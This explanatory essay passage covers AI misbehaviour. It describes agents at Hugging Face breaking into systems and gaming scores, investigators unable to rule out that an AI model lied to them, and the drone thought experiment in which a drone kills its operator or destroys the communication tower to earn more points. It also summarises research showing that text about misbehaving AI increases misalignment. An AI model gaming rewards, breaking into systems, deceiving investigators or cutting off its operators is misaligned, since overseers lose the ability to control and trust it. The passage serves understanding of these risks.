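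The investigators also depended partly on AI. The records were so long that they had to let GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, even though Sol accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had lied to them, but they say they could not have finished in time without it. Hugging Face tried to use leading AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work. Such problems would make it harder for people to stay in charge by supervising AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to.

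It is unclear how far this applies to the AI that ordinary people use. OpenAI reports that an internal research model, which it never meant to release, did most of the damage, and OpenAI had switched off some of Sol's safeguards for the test. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also found that the tendency to break into systems "can drop over 100x" with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. If an agent would otherwise break in on one run in ten, a hundredfold drop would reduce that to one in a thousand, which is a great improvement but still a problem for a company with millions of users. One investigator, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and feared that it might be the last.

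### The drone that killed its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who was in charge of AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London a more dramatic story, about a simulation that never took place. In the story, a drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After it was trained not to do that, it destroyed the tower that the operator used to communicate with it.

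Newspapers around the world reported this as a test that the Air Force had run. The Air Force denied it, and Hamilton then told the conference's hosts, the Royal Aeronautical Society, that he "mis-spoke". He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military and said that the Air Force had never run it, so no drone had killed its operator, even in a simulation. Like the tale of Alpha shooting its inventor, the story spread because readers already knew stories about machines turning on people.

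A thought experiment can still contain sound reasoning. Suppose the drone earns 10 points for each of ten missile sites it destroys, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. The drone earns 70 points if it obeys and 100 if it kills him and destroys every site. If the designers subtract 50 points for killing him, that plan earns only 50, but destroying the tower that transmits his orders still earns 100. The designers would have to foresee each such plan and set a penalty for it.

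Designers could also award points only for strikes that the operator has approved. The drone would then earn nothing without him, and both of Hamilton's plots would fail. Hamilton's version therefore depends on a scoring rule that a careful designer would avoid. Even under the approval rule, though, the drone would gain by persuading the operator to approve more strikes, perhaps by making a hospital look like a missile site. In the real case at Hugging Face, the agents focused mainly on the scoring itself.

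### Can stories make a machine misbehave?

Yudkowsky warned people not to treat stories about robots as evidence of what machines will do. Language models complicate this warning because they learn from human writing, which includes *Frankenstein*, *R.U.R.*, the newspapers of 2023 and many arguments about AI taking over. If most of what a model learns about AI describes it behaving badly, the model might behave the same way when it has to act as an AI itself.

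In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from the beginning on different mixtures of text. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave noticeably more in tests, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 per cent. The usual later training, which teaches a model to be a helpful assistant, weakened both effects but did not remove them.

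This is good evidence that such texts can matter, because the researchers controlled what each model was trained on. But the models had only 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and a larger model with much more later training might show less of the effect. The researchers also added artificial documents in bulk, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference existing robot stories make.

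Reading about bad robots is also a weak explanation for what happened in July. The agents at Hugging Face talked about scores, clues and impossible tasks. OpenAI had found that its training sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles, and a model could learn to do that without having read any stories about dangerous machines.
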